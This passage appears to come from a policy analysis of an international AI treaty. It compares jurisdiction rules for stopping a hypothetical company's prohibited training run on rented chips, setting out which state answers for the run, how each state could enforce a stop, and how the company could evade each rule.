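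| Host first, home as fallback | Malaysia, then Singapore | Malaysia at the site, then Singapore against the company | False inspection reports | Choose a lax host and register in a lax state |

Suppose an employee reveals the run on day 20. Under the location rule, Malaysia can cut the power that afternoon. The incorporation rule would instead let Singapore freeze Merbau's bank accounts just as quickly, but that may not stop the chips. If the operator bills monthly and allows 30 days for payment, the first bill is not due until about day 60, when the run has already crossed the threshold. Singapore could also order the directors to stop the run, which works if they live in Singapore and fear prosecution, but less well if they are in London or Beijing.

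China could probably stop the run faster than Singapore, because the parent can replace Merbau's directors. The Manus case showed how much pressure Beijing can put on a company that has moved away. But a government that wanted the finished model could delay until day 49, and under the parent rule no other state would have a duty to step in.

Under the fallback rule, with a five-day deadline for Malaysia's inspection report, Singapore could take over on day 6. It would have plenty of time, about six weeks, but the same weak tools as under the incorporation rule.

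Sponsorship works without anyone having to discover the run, as long as the operator and the host check for a certificate. Without a certificate, Merbau gets no chips on the first day, but safe runs also have to wait for one.

The differences are larger if Malaysia is not a member.

| Rule | Who answers | Who can enforce | What it misses | How Merbau could escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Singapore | Singapore, against the company | Any evidence that only the site can provide | Register in Malaysia |
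| Ultimate parent | China | China, through the parent | The same evidence | Have the parent sell control to a Malaysian buyer |
| Compute location | Nobody | Nobody under the treaty | Every run in Malaysia | It has nothing to escape |
| Sponsorship | Singapore and China | Both, by refusing a certificate; the United States, through its operator | Runs on a Malaysian operator's chips | Rent from a Malaysian operator |
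| Host first, home as fallback | Singapore, from the first day | Singapore, against the company | The host's inspection report | Register in Malaysia |

The location rule offers the clearest enforcement, but only when the host state is a treaty member. Otherwise it offers none. The fallback rule improves on this only while Merbau stays registered in Singapore. If Merbau re-registered in Malaysia, its home and host states would both be outside the treaty, and no state would answer for it. The parent rule would still apply after that move because the owners in Beijing would be the same.

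Sponsorship survives it too, for a different reason. A non-member cannot issue a certificate, so the American operator would have to turn Merbau away.

That protection ends if Merbau rents from a Malaysian operator that already has enough chips, because no member could order that operator to refuse. Singapore and China could still punish the company or pressure its owners, but they already had those powers under the simpler rules.
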